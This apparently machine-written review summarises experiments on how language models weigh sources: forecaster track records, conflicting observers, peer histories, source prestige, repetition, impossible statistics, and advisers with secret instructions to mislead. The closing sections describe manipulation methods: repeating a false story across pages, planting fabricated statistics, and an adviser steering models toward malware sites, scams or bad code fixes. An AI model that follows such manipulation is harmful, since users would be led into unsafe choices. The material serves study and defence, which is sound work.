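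### Two villagers and a river

Guan set the forecasting experiment in Harrow, an invented riverside village. Two villagers, Oren and Teo, predict each week what the Sunday reading of the river will show, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot. A table in the prompt lists the question, both men's answers and the recorded outcome for each of twenty weeks. One man is right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than tossing a coin. Guan varied which man was the better forecaster and the order of the table's entries.

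The model then read a new claim and said how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. In separate prompts, the better forecaster made the claim, the worse one made it, or nobody did. Guan measured the effect of the record as

D = C_strong − C_weak,

where C_strong is the model's belief in the claim when the better forecaster makes it, and C_weak is its belief when the other man does. The table gives D for six models from five developers and four kinds of claim.

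| Model | New river forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes of village events | Spiritual causes of the same events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

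For new forecasts, the trusting learner described earlier, who expects a stranger to be right three times in four, should show a gap of about 33 points. Four of the six models came within about eight points of that. Qwen's gap was slightly over 40 points, the most that a learner who only counts right and wrong answers could show. The excess may be chance, or it may be because the log also shows how often the river floods, which the calculation ignores.

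GPT-5's small gap may come from miscounting. When Guan asked how many weeks the better man had been right, GPT-5 answered 14.25 on average instead of 18. If its count for the other man was 10, the trusting learner's gap would be 4.25/24, or about 18 points, which is close to GPT-5's 19.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this study, which may explain the miscounting.

Guan also asked the models which man they would consult, much as psychologists ask children. All six models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. Judged by this question alone, Llama and Qwen would look the same, although Qwen's belief moved more than twice as far as Llama's.

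### Goat pens and spirits

Guan then tested how far the record's influence extended. For example, Harrow has a fever every summer, and the prompt included one of two explanations, either that the fever starts in the goat pens on the east bank or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. Guan used eight such pairs of explanations, and no prompt identified the true cause.

Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster more on natural causes, in some cases about as much as on river forecasts, but gave that forecaster almost no extra credit on spiritual causes. Llama used the record only for new forecasts, and ignored it even for questions such as whether the ford was deeper before the village built its bridge.

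There is no correct answer to how much a record in one subject should count in another. Skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowing where a fever starts, so Llama's caution is defensible. The other models may have inferred from the record that the man is a careful observer in general. Preschoolers were closer to Llama in this respect, since they did not expect an expert on dogs to know the names of manufactured objects.

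When nobody endorsed a spiritual cause, the models rated it between 0% and 7% likely. This low starting point could explain the small gaps in the spiritual results, but only for a model that starts at practically zero, as Qwen and Llama did. If a model gives a claim a 5% chance and treats the record as equally relevant to spirits and rivers, then by Bayes' rule the better forecaster's endorsement should raise the claim to about 27% and the other man's to about 6%. That would be a gap of 21 points, but no model showed a gap of more than 6.

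Guan checked this by telling the models that they had always lived in Harrow, where everyone knew that the river, the mill and the burial ground had spirits. Belief in spiritual causes that nobody had endorsed rose to between 26% and 63%. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 to natural ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller difference in the same direction. In Qwen, the difference disappeared, which fits its starting point of zero. Guan asked most models each question only once, and a model told that it is a villager may be playing a part rather than weighing evidence.

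### What the forecaster says about his method

In another version, one sentence explained how the better man made his forecasts, either by reading a marked post in the water every morning or by learning from a river spirit what would happen. The log of his successes was the same in both cases.

Every model trusted the better forecaster's natural explanations less when he credited the spirit, by about 5 to 18 points. Sonnet's gap in trust between him and the worse forecaster fell from 22.9 to 7.9. GPT-5's fell from 11.5 to −4.7, so it believed him slightly less than the worse forecaster. Crediting the spirit gained him almost no trust on spiritual questions. The results were more mixed when Guan had told the models that spirits exist. Sonnet's gap on spiritual causes was then 14.4 if the better forecaster credited the spirit and 3.0 if he credited the post, though it had found the claims about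 equally plausible beforehand. Qwen's gap rose by as much, from 8.4 to 19.8, but its gap on natural causes rose too, so it seems to have trusted him more in general. Llama's gap on spiritual causes rose from −15.6 to 3.8, about where it was when he gave no explanation.

This penalty is reasonable for questions about causes, because a man who misunderstands why his own forecasts succeed may well misunderstand why people fall ill. But the measuring post is also a reason for caution, because anyone can read it and it gives no information about goats. Some models trusted the forecaster's natural explanations less once the prompt mentioned the post, with DeepSeek's gap falling from 30.3 to 23.2. Sonnet's hardly changed, and Qwen's rose from 18.2 to 26.0. Similarly, four-year-olds preferred an informant who had answered unaided to one who had needed help.

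When Guan had the man credit an "intuitive sense" of the river instead, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek trusted him to a degree between the other two versions. These models seem to penalize the appeal to spirits in particular. Haiku and Qwen trusted him about as little with intuition as with the spirit, so they may discount any method they cannot check.

Models also distinguished spiritual from natural claims without a record in the prompt. In another of Guan's experiments, a particle physicist or a spiritual leader made deliberately meaningless New Age statements. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve tests, but mostly switched to the physicist when Guan rewrote the statements with words such as "entropy". Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the effect may depend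 on their wording.

In the other experiment, a trusted expert who shared a person's belief said that how it worked was "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 1.13 points out of seven for scientific beliefs and by 0.61 for religious ones. Guan asked the models to answer as those same people, using their survey responses. The models' confidence fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points on science and barely changed on religion. Their starting confidence was close to that of the people they were imitating, so a model can match what somebody believes without matching how that person responds to an expert.

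### Knowing who is better and ignoring it

In Harrow, each prompt asked about one claim from one man. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources contradict each other, as they do in the psychologists' naming task. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt describes eight earlier reports from each observer and what a trusted check found. One observer was right in seven of the eight reports and the other in four.

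The researchers then exchanged the two histories and left everything else the same. A model that relies on the histories should now choose the other cabinet. If B is the second observer's answer, the effect of the exchange is

Δ = P(B | second observer has the better history) − P(B | first observer has the better history).

A model that always sides with the observer who has the better history scores 100 points, and one that ignores the histories scores 0. In a separate request, the researchers asked which observer had been right more often.

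The trusting learner from the Harrow comparison would give the better observer's answer a probability of 25/32, or 78%. She would score 100 if she always picked the likelier answer, and 56 if she picked each answer in proportion to its probability. The table gives results on the 300 most tightly matched scenarios for the eight models that nearly always identified the better observer.

| Model | Identified the better observer | Effect of exchanging the histories |
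|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

These models are almost equally good at recognising the better source, but they differ as much as possible in how much they use that knowledge. Failing to notice the histories doesn't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both before and after the exchange, the effect was still only 0.7 points. The other five models were smaller. They identified the better observer less reliably or often failed to give a usable answer, and exchanging the histories moved none of them by more than nine points.

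Naming the better observer is also easy. Qwen3.5-27B named the right one 99% of the time, but gave both observers' exact scores only 55% of the time. When both had been right seven times out of eight, it never answered that their records were equal. GPT-5.4 did so in only 4% of these cases, and GPT-6 Sol in 99%. A model can therefore identify the better source without a good estimate of how much better it is, and the weight it gives the source should depend on that estimate.

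A score near zero is not necessarily a mistake. The prompt also contained a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, and the later reports did not fully identify the binder. A model could reasonably have decided that the conflicting reports cancelled out and relied on the trusted record. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted neither answer as correct. But for Qwen3.8-27B, a clear difference between the histories did not decide the answer in any of 300 scenarios, which suggests that the model gave the histories no weight.

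Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest gap of any model in Harrow, so it probably doesn't simply disregard records. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Guan's models judged one claim at a time, on the same subject as the record, and could think briefly in writing before answering. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation, and ran all the Qwen models with extended reasoning switched off. They ran the commercial models with their makers' usual settings, so some of the difference between Qwen and GPT-6 Sol may come from the chance to reason first. That can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5.4 scored only 6.3.

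### What moved the models instead

Zhang and colleagues varied other features of the scenarios one at a time and measured how often the model's choice changed.

Two reports deserve more weight when they come from separate observations than when they repeat the same one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to this difference (70 points), as did Claude Opus 4.7 (55 points). GPT-6 Sol barely responded in the same test (0.7 points) but moved by 42 points in a simpler one, so its sensitivity depended on how the scenario presented the evidence. Timing also matters, because a report about noon should override a record from 10:00, but a report about 8:00 should not. GPT-6 Sol followed this rule almost perfectly.

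Some models also responded to features that should not matter. Qwen3.5-27B favoured whichever piece of evidence came last in the prompt, by 44 points, and InternVL3.5-14B favoured whichever came first, by 39. For Qwen3.5-27B, the order of the paragraphs had about sixty times the effect of the observers' track records. When the same messenger repeated a claim, Claude Opus 4.7 became 17 points more likely to accept it. GPT-6 Sol became 23 points less likely to do so, although repetition is not evidence against a claim.

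All eight models in the table answered correctly at least about 97% of the time when a trusted check at the relevant time settled the question. They differed only when they had to weigh conflicting evidence, so tests with clear answers would not reveal the differences.

### Prompts that make the record count

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the histories by inserting one of four passages just before the final question. None of the passages added new evidence. The table gives the effect, in points, of exchanging the two histories in each case, over all 500 scenarios.

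| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The arranged facts, with a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events happened. Repeated reports of one observation were not to count as support for each other, and the order of the text was not to determine the answer. The rule contained no hint of the answer. Adding it to the arranged facts raised the effect of the histories by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B.

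The two models already had the information, since repeating it near the question made a difference. Arranging it neatly added little. The large gain from the rule came partly from the models following an instruction, because the rule names reliability as something to consider. A four-year-old who prefers the woman who called a ball a ball has had no such instruction. The result is still useful for people writing prompts, and the models still correctly answered every question that a trusted check had settled.

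The method did not work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B ignored the histories whatever the researchers added, although the rule raised the effect of whether reports were independent from 36 to 58 points. In a separate test on 300 scenarios, adding the observers' exact scores to the prompt raised the effect of the histories to more than 20 points in both 27B models in the table, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B, which is not in the table. Zhang and colleagues did not try the weighing rule on Qwen3.8-27B.

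### Past answers that nobody has marked

In the experiments so far, the prompt identifies which earlier claims were right. Children in the naming task must work this out from what they already know. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models a similar problem. Each prompt contained several earlier questions with answers from a few other AI models (peers) but no answer key, followed by a new question with the same peers' answers. To use the history, a model had to judge for itself which old answers were right.

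The researchers began with two small models of about 3 billion parameters and two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Correct final answers were rewarded. To see whether the models had learned to use the peers' records, the researchers switched the peers' behaviour in the test, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer.

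When the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy changed by about five points at most, whereas a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. The models were judging the answers and ignoring who gave them. That works well when a model can tell a sound argument from a bad one, but these models often could not. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

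The reward probably caused this. In training, the reliable peer also gave the right answer to the current question, so a model could earn its reward by picking the more convincing answer without reading the history. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* describes a related effect in a small model trained on artificial questions. Training rewarded the model equally for following hints from an informative source and from a useless one. Afterwards, its answers shifted substantially towards the useless source's hints, though less than towards the informative source's.

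Zhou and colleagues responded by splitting the task into two steps:

B = M(H), then Y = M(B, Q, R),

where M is the model, H is the history, Q is the new question and R is the peers' answers to it. In the first step, the model sees only the history and writes a summary B of how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees the summary, the question and the new answers, but not the history, and gives its own answer Y. Since it has not yet seen the new answers when it writes the summary, it cannot decide that a peer is reliable merely because the peer's latest answer sounds good.

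Splitting the task into two steps helped even without training. When the peers gave answers but no reasoning, one small model's accuracy on coding problems rose from 50% to 76%. The researchers then trained both steps, rewarding the first for naming the reliable peer and the second for a correct answer. Adding the reward for naming the peer to the original one-step method lowered accuracy on mathematics from 73% to 62%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

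### How well the two-step method worked

The main experiment used four peers and five earlier questions. In its harder version, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued confidently for wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when the models saw the peers' answers but not their arguments. The last column covers cases where the peer with the perfect record was wrong and another peer was right.

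| Model | No history | Two steps | Two steps, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, after training | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini amount to three or four questions and could be luck. Gemini's improvement is much larger, and the last column shows that it came from using the record. When the trusted peer was wrong, Gemini did far worse than it had with no history.

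Relying on a record can lower accuracy when all the sources are wrong. When all four peers were wrong on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 35% with the two-step method and 72.5% without the history. The 35% rose to 55% when the model first worked out its own answer and was then given that answer along with the peers'.

The models were good at judging for themselves whether a peer's past answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, the five tested identified the reliable peer 87% to 99% of the time when they saw only answers. On the harder GPQA questions, the three larger models still did so 85% to 92.5% of the time, but the two small ones did so only 40% and 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell who got it right, just as a child can't judge a speaker from an error about an unfamiliar object.

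Even a short history helped. With the peers' arguments visible, DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 89% after two earlier questions, 93% after five and 97% after eight, compared with 80% to 83% without the history. Two questions are fewer than the four objects in the naming task, but the peers were easy to judge because each was always right or always wrong.

When the peers were real models of different strengths, each trying to answer correctly, the method helped less and sometimes hurt. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped from 87.8% to 85.6%. The researchers suggest that it dropped because the strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, which presumably had much the same knowledge.

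### What the children had to do that the models did not

A record in a prompt removes most of what makes the naming task hard for a three-year-old. She has to notice each mistake as it happens, with nothing marking it as wrong, and remember which of two similar women made it. A model can look back at the whole table when it answers. Zhou and colleagues' models also had to mark the old answers themselves, but they could see every answer next to the name of the peer who gave it.

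The evidence is more mixed when a model has to learn about a partner by working with it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how models rely on imperfect partners, including when they check a partner's work. The models often overreacted to evidence, for example by buying too much protection against mistakes. Some bought checks that could not have improved their decisions, while others failed to use informative feedback that ordinary cooperation already provided. These are failures to turn experience into a record, which Guan's and Zhang's models did not have to do.

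The other difference is that children kept their preference for at least a week, while a model loses the record when the conversation ends. Developers can save notes for later prompts, but *Σ-Mem* (2026) points out that a saved or summarised conversation does not make clear which participant turned out to be right, or on which kinds of task. It proposes a separate memory that keeps evidence of each peer's past competence and of which peers tend to succeed or fail together. Knowing which peers succeed or fail together helps a model tell independent agreement from shared error.

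Remembering peers does not guarantee better answers either. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that lasting memory of peers changed whom AI agents asked for help, but found no gain in the accuracy of their answers. Peers in that experiment differed mainly in what evidence they had, not in how well they used it. A peer who had the right document for the last question may not have it for the next one, so in this setting a good record may be little help in choosing whom to ask.

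## What assumptions about sources do models already bring, and what can overturn them?

Language models trust some kinds of source more than others before they have seen any track record. When two claims conflict, most models favor a government agency over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person or a social media account. These priors are easy to overturn. Repeating a weak source's claim once can often make models favor it, and a lone source can prevail by quoting precise statistics, even impossible ones. Models also follow advisers who are trying to mislead them, although they can usually tell that the advice is bad when asked to rate it.

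### Invented agencies and invented people

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts so that models could not answer from prior knowledge. They started with 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The sources were newspapers (such as the "Herald" of a made-up town), government offices (such as that town's civil registry), people with common American names, and social media accounts (such as @GrantedMortal7505).

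Each prompt contained two small tables that disagreed about one detail, and asked about that detail with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured the change:

SP = P(A | sources) − P(A | no sources).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a civil registry supports A and a social media account supports B. Its preference for the registry is then 15 points. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any existing bias toward one answer, and showing the tables in both orders balances out any bias toward whichever comes first.

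The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 preferred government and newspaper sources to people and social media accounts, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. All the models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

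The prompts never contained enough information to answer the question. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

This ranking is a sensible default, since a civil registry is probably a more reliable source for birth dates than a stranger. But the best source depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and most date from 2024 or early 2025.

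### Trust in a verb ending

Turkish speakers' grammar can reflect how far they trust a source. Turkish has two common past-tense endings. Speakers typically use -DI for events they witnessed or are sure of, and -mIş for events they inferred or heard about. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The speaker has only heard about the event in both cases, so any difference must come from how far she trusts the source. Among answers that used either ending, 68% had -DI when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it was doubtful.

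Ten language models showed no such consistent pattern. When they completed the sentences freely, Google's Gemma-3-27B used -DI 98.5% of the time for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for doubtful ones, a shift in the same direction as people's. Orbita shifted the opposite way, from 67.5% to 81.5%, and several other models produced few usable answers. When the models had to pick one of two completed verbs, most shifted in the expected direction, but no model's shift was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of models tested.

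Karakaş and Şimşek find a clear gap between people and models, though part of it may come from sample size. Gemma-2-9B's choice of -DI fell from 60% to 44%, the same 16-point drop as people's, but its result was based on 200 sentences and theirs on 3,000 responses. Most of the models were also small, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest current ones.

### Real newspapers, journals and shops

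A model can draw on what it has learned about real sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names attached, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content should have picked each outlet equally often. The larger models instead strongly preferred some outlets, and the models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested eight models that read images and reports that they also hold priors about the credibility of news outlets.

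These preferences can depend on the subject. When the models recommended research papers, they chose those from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% of the time for computer vision. Similarly, they picked the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. The models therefore do not simply sort sources into good and bad, as a child with a global impression of a person might.

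Models can have trouble recognising a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when it gave the organisation's handle on X. A model that fails to connect a handle with its owner may also fail to detect an impostor with a similar handle.

Khan and colleagues then had models choose one real article for each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

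It is unclear where the preferences come from. The researchers counted how often each outlet appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. Fine-tuning plays a part, because two models built from the same version of Llama ended up with markedly different preferences.

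A strong preference may still be a poor guide to reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues used 132 news outlets in their study of numerical claims, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable outlets at each of three levels of popularity, so popularity did not predict reliability. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moved towards its claim was about 0.03, and for popularity it was about 0.07. When two outlets made the same claim, the models moved further towards it for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

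Prompts saying that a web search had confirmed what the outlet reported made little difference. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at judging its source. GPT-5 (2025), the newest model tested, had the best score for judging claims but an ordinary one for judging sources.

These results seem to conflict with Schuster's and Khan's, where sources mattered a great deal, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Ashkinaze's models already had an answer and were shown one claim at a time, so they never had to compare two sources. The sources were also all news outlets, which differ less obviously than a civil registry and an anonymous account. A test in which the model must choose between two sources may reveal a preference that has little effect on its answers when it is shown only one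 of them.

### What models answer when asked whom they trust

Reliability had a weak effect in Ashkinaze's study because, as described earlier, the models misjudged the outlets and acted only partly on their own ratings. Larger models might correct the ratings by learning more about each outlet, but that would not make them act on what they know.

Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' behaviour when the same kinds of source disagreed. In 139 of 195 cases (15 comparisons for each of 13 models), the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked and the other when it had to answer a question. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible than younger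 people, but sided with younger people when the two groups' claims conflicted.

Khan and colleagues report the same problem with follower counts. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with more followers when choosing between stories. So asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict whose claims it will repeat.

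*The SMeL Test* (August 2025) gives an older baseline for how models use sources they can recognize as unreliable. Its documents describe fictional subjects, such as a government institute whose annual budget is $11 billion according to an encyclopedia and $9.5 billion according to a piece of fan fiction. When the prompt included both documents, OpenAI's o3 gave the wrong figure only about 3% of the time. When the fan fiction was the only document with an answer, o3 repeated its figure 99.8% of the time, although the prompt told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when it was unsure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71% of the time.

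The models could reject a bad source when a better one offered another answer, but not when they had no other answer. Three-year-olds have the same difficulty when the only person advising them is wrong. The models, though, could have answered "I don't know", which the prompt explicitly allowed.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether the ranking of sources held when the weakest kind of source outnumbered the strongest. In three arrangements, a government office made one claim and social media accounts made the other. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the models, on average, compared with a single claim from each side.

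| Support for the social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. In the second, the models kept the government's claim, although two accounts supported the social media claim. They were evidently responding to the repeated text rather than the number of sources.

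By the formula for weighing a source, when there are two possible answers, a claim from a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 9, and a claim from a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the government is right 90% of the time and an account that is right 60% of the time contradicts it, the government's answer has a probability of 86%. A second, independent account that is equally accurate and also contradicts the government lowers this to 80%. If the first account merely repeats itself, the probability should stay at 86%. With other accuracies, two independent accounts could rightly outweigh the government, but one account repeating itself should never change the probability, however accurate the sources are.

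Children side with a majority too, but the adults in those experiments were separate people pointing to the same object. People do have a related weakness, the *illusory truth effect*, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have heard it before. For models, the danger is that someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false story can publish it on several pages and hope that a search returns more than one.

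Asking the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Newer models may respond differently to repetition. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, repeating a claim made Claude Opus 4.7 somewhat more likely to accept it and GPT-6 Sol less likely.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

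Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

L = 0.2 D(T₁, S₁) + 0.8 D(T₁, S₂).

T₁ is the teacher's set of answer probabilities when each table appears once, S₁ is the student's for the same prompt, and S₂ is the student's when one table appears twice. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would without the repetition.

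The training used only newspapers and people as sources, and the test used government offices and social media accounts. The test prompt also asked the model to consider the credibility of the sources, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt. When a claim with no source appeared twice against a government claim, repetition moved the original model by 45.9 points and the new model by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. When nothing was repeated, the new model kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the government claim. When the repeated claim came from social media accounts instead, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

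The last result also shows why repetition overrode the source preference so easily. Gemma-3-4B originally preferred the government to a social media account by only 3.4 points, so almost any other influence could outweigh that preference. With the training and the new prompt, the preference rose to 9.1 points, which is still small.

Because the teacher is the original model, the method preserves that model's ranking of sources, even if the ranking is bad. It also makes the student treat two separate accounts with identical tables more like two accounts named above one table. This is right if one account copied the other, but it discards evidence if each checked the fact independently. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked on their prompts. On the real web, the same claim appears in different words, and no one has yet shown that the training transfers to that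 setting.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by how it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, set up a conversation in which four colleagues and outside sources gave estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst disagreed with some or all of the others. The researchers varied how the analyst supported the estimate, and measured the analyst's influence on the model's answer as

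SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the others'. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the analyst.

In one version, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. With 2,400 customers, it should be about 3.5 points wide, but this one was 0.06 points wide, which would require around 8 million customers. When the models saw the claim alone and were told to review its statistics, all six identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. They did worse on the flaws in two other scenarios, which took more specialised knowledge to notice.

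In the group conversation, they mostly stopped using this ability. The table shows the analyst's influence when all the others disagreed, averaged over the three scenarios. The last two columns show the results when the researchers added a checklist of the exact checks to run.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
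| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In the customer scenario, the models questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning only 12% to 29% of the time, and about half or more of those replies still endorsed the analyst. In one case, the others' estimates averaged 82% and the analyst's was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" but then settled on 52–55%, at least 80% of the way from the others' average to the analyst's estimate.

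The pull was strongest when the analyst disagreed with all the other sources. When a majority agreed with the analyst, the presentation of the evidence made almost no difference, because the model followed the majority. This is partly a result of the measure, which can hardly distinguish the analyst's influence from that of colleagues who hold the same view. Still, these models do not need agreement from others to accept fabricated statistics. A lone dissenter who writes like a careful analyst can outweigh three other sources, whether or not the numbers make sense.

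Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt taught the models to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, because the prompts that reduced trust in impossible statistics also reduced trust in valid ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion. With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, and in GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28 while trust in valid statistics hardly fell. The models can apply the checks when someone lists them. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the statistics when they wrote the list, and a user reading an unfamiliar report would not have that knowledge.

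Children likewise preferred the puppet that gave more detail, but not when they could see that its statements were false. The models could also find the error, but only when told to look for it.

### Advisers who mean harm

Models face a harder test when an adviser has the right answer and tries to steer them to a wrong one. The October 2026 version of *Under the Influence*, by Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), tests six models from that year, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that repaired a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead, sent them suggestions.

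Without advice, the models averaged between 67% and 74% across the three kinds of task. Helpful advice raised the success rate by about 20 points, to 91%. Misleading advice lowered it by about 41 points, though Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code. There were only 24 tasks, so figures for one model on one kind of task are rough.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). Misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. On average, the models could tell good advice from bad, but they often followed bad advice when they weren't asked to rate it. Similarly, four-year-olds in the sticker experiments identified the trickers as liars but took their advice anyway.

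Adding a warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points. A more elaborate method, which Robinson and colleagues call a vigilance harness, recovered 36. It asks the model three separate questions: what the adviser is recommending, how good that action would be (without showing the adviser's message), and what the model would do by itself. It also keeps a running estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1, and updates it after each rating *v*:

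λ ← λ + 0.5 |v| (p − λ),

where *p* is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the adviser is helpful given the rating. If the adviser and the model disagree, the method takes the adviser's choice only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds unaided.

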